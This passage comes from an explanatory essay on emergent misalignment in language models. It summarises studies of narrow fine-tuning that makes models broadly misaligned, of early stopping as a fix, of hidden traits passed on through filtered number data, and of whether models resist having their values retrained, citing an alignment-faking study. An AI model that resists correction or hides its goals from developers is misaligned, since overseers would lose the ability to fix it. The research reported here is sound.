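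This suggests that the models didn't develop a new goal from scratch. A language model learns from its training text how many kinds of people talk, including malicious ones, and further training on bad advice may make it act more like the malicious ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It also reports that a training penalty on the features linked to misalignment stopped working on a second pass through the data, because further training bypassed the penalty. Completely blocking the relevant directions in the model's internal activity still worked after a second pass.

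If the greenhouse controller worked like this, rewarding it for overwatering might also lead it to lie to the grower about the electricity bill. The reward would have made it more like the sort of assistant that ruins plants, and such an assistant might also lie.

Researchers disagree about how common and how serious the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested for it in 12 models whose weights are public. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. One model's secure-code copy answered that it would end the friendship, while its insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun.

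They ran the experiment twice with each of the 12 models, changing the random numbers used in training. Only two models, both very large, were clearly misaligned both times, and three more were misaligned once. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the original study got a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions its researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

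More encouragingly, the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. The table shows the last point at which Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant misalignment, and how much of the coding skill the model had learned by then. The full training took 40 steps.

| Model | Run | Last safe step | Share of the skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
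| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87% |

Developers could therefore avoid much of the problem by stopping training early, but to know when to stop, they have to test for the right kind of misbehaviour. A model can also pass such a test because the test is too small to detect a slight change. In a further experiment with medical training, stopping early prevented models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases, which suggests that side effects are harder to avoid when they resemble the task itself.

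A single misalignment rate also combines different kinds of misbehaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 sets of harmful or misleading examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training, since a model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice has only learned its task. They also trained matching copies on good answers to the same training questions, and these copies hardly changed.

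Models that misbehaved at almost the same overall rate often did so in quite different ways. This fits better with narrow training strengthening a loose collection of tendencies, which depends on the model and the examples, than with it always giving models one new final goal, such as harming people. If it did, we might expect their misbehaviour to look more alike. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set of examples, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

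Developers can't always spot harmful training material by reading it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though the numbers had no apparent connection to a model's values.

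This kind of change is in the weights and lasts after the context is gone, so it is a better candidate for a change of goal than the drift in the stock market. But the tests consist only of questions and short answers. Recommending a bank robbery is different from attempting one, and nobody has shown that the model would work towards harmful results over a long task or value them for their own sake. Finding a feature that controls the answers helps explain what causes them, but the feature corresponds to a persona, which is not the same as a final goal.

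### Whether models resist having their values changed

Language models' values mostly seem easy to train away, although the goal-preservation argument predicts that models would protect them. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about cars was enough to undo much of its training as a harmless assistant. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues trained it on only 200 harmless examples, and the misalignment disappeared from their tests.

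Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned at first declined more than the others. A model with a high score has more room to drop, and some models may be more sensitive to any kind of training. Still, we wouldn't expect this result if having good values helped a model keep them.

It's also easy to mistake other effects for resistance. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made it misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to correct this, and the model stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice, as though it had learned to resist.

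But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again. The apparent lasting improvement in its values came largely from the difference in length. Rao and colleagues tested a single model, so their result doesn't refute the recovery that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. But it shows that a recovery after a few hundred examples needs careful checking before anyone concludes that the model's values have changed back.

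A model can also appear to have changed when it has only stopped showing an old tendency. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method called inoculation prompting, which changes the training data so that a model is less likely to pick up unwanted behaviour. In one model it reduced emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3%, but the right prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. This was because the training had only made the behaviour less likely to appear in ordinary conversation, not because the model had tried to resist the change.

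However, there is some evidence that language models try to preserve their goals. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, which found that models sometimes try to stop developers from changing the models' values, even when they aren't prompted to.

This is the most direct evidence here that training can give a model a goal of its own, because the model acted on something that wasn't in its instructions. It's also much closer to what Bostrom and Omohundro had in mind than a model that keeps buying the wrong shares. Even so, a model might defend its values because it cares about their effects on the world, or because it has read many stories in which people and machines defend theirs. If it cares about the effects, it should keep defending its values in unfamiliar situations, even when that means giving up other things it seems to want. If it is following the stories,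 its resistance might disappear once the situation no longer resembles them.

Whether a model's goals are good matters more as the model gets better at sticking to them over long tasks. Menon and colleagues point out that drift currently limits how much harm a deceptive model could do, because it would have trouble pursuing a hidden goal for long. Developers are working hard to eliminate drift because it also makes assistants less useful on long tasks. A model that didn't drift would be more useful if its goals were good, but if they were bad, it would also be better at protecting them from people trying to correct it.
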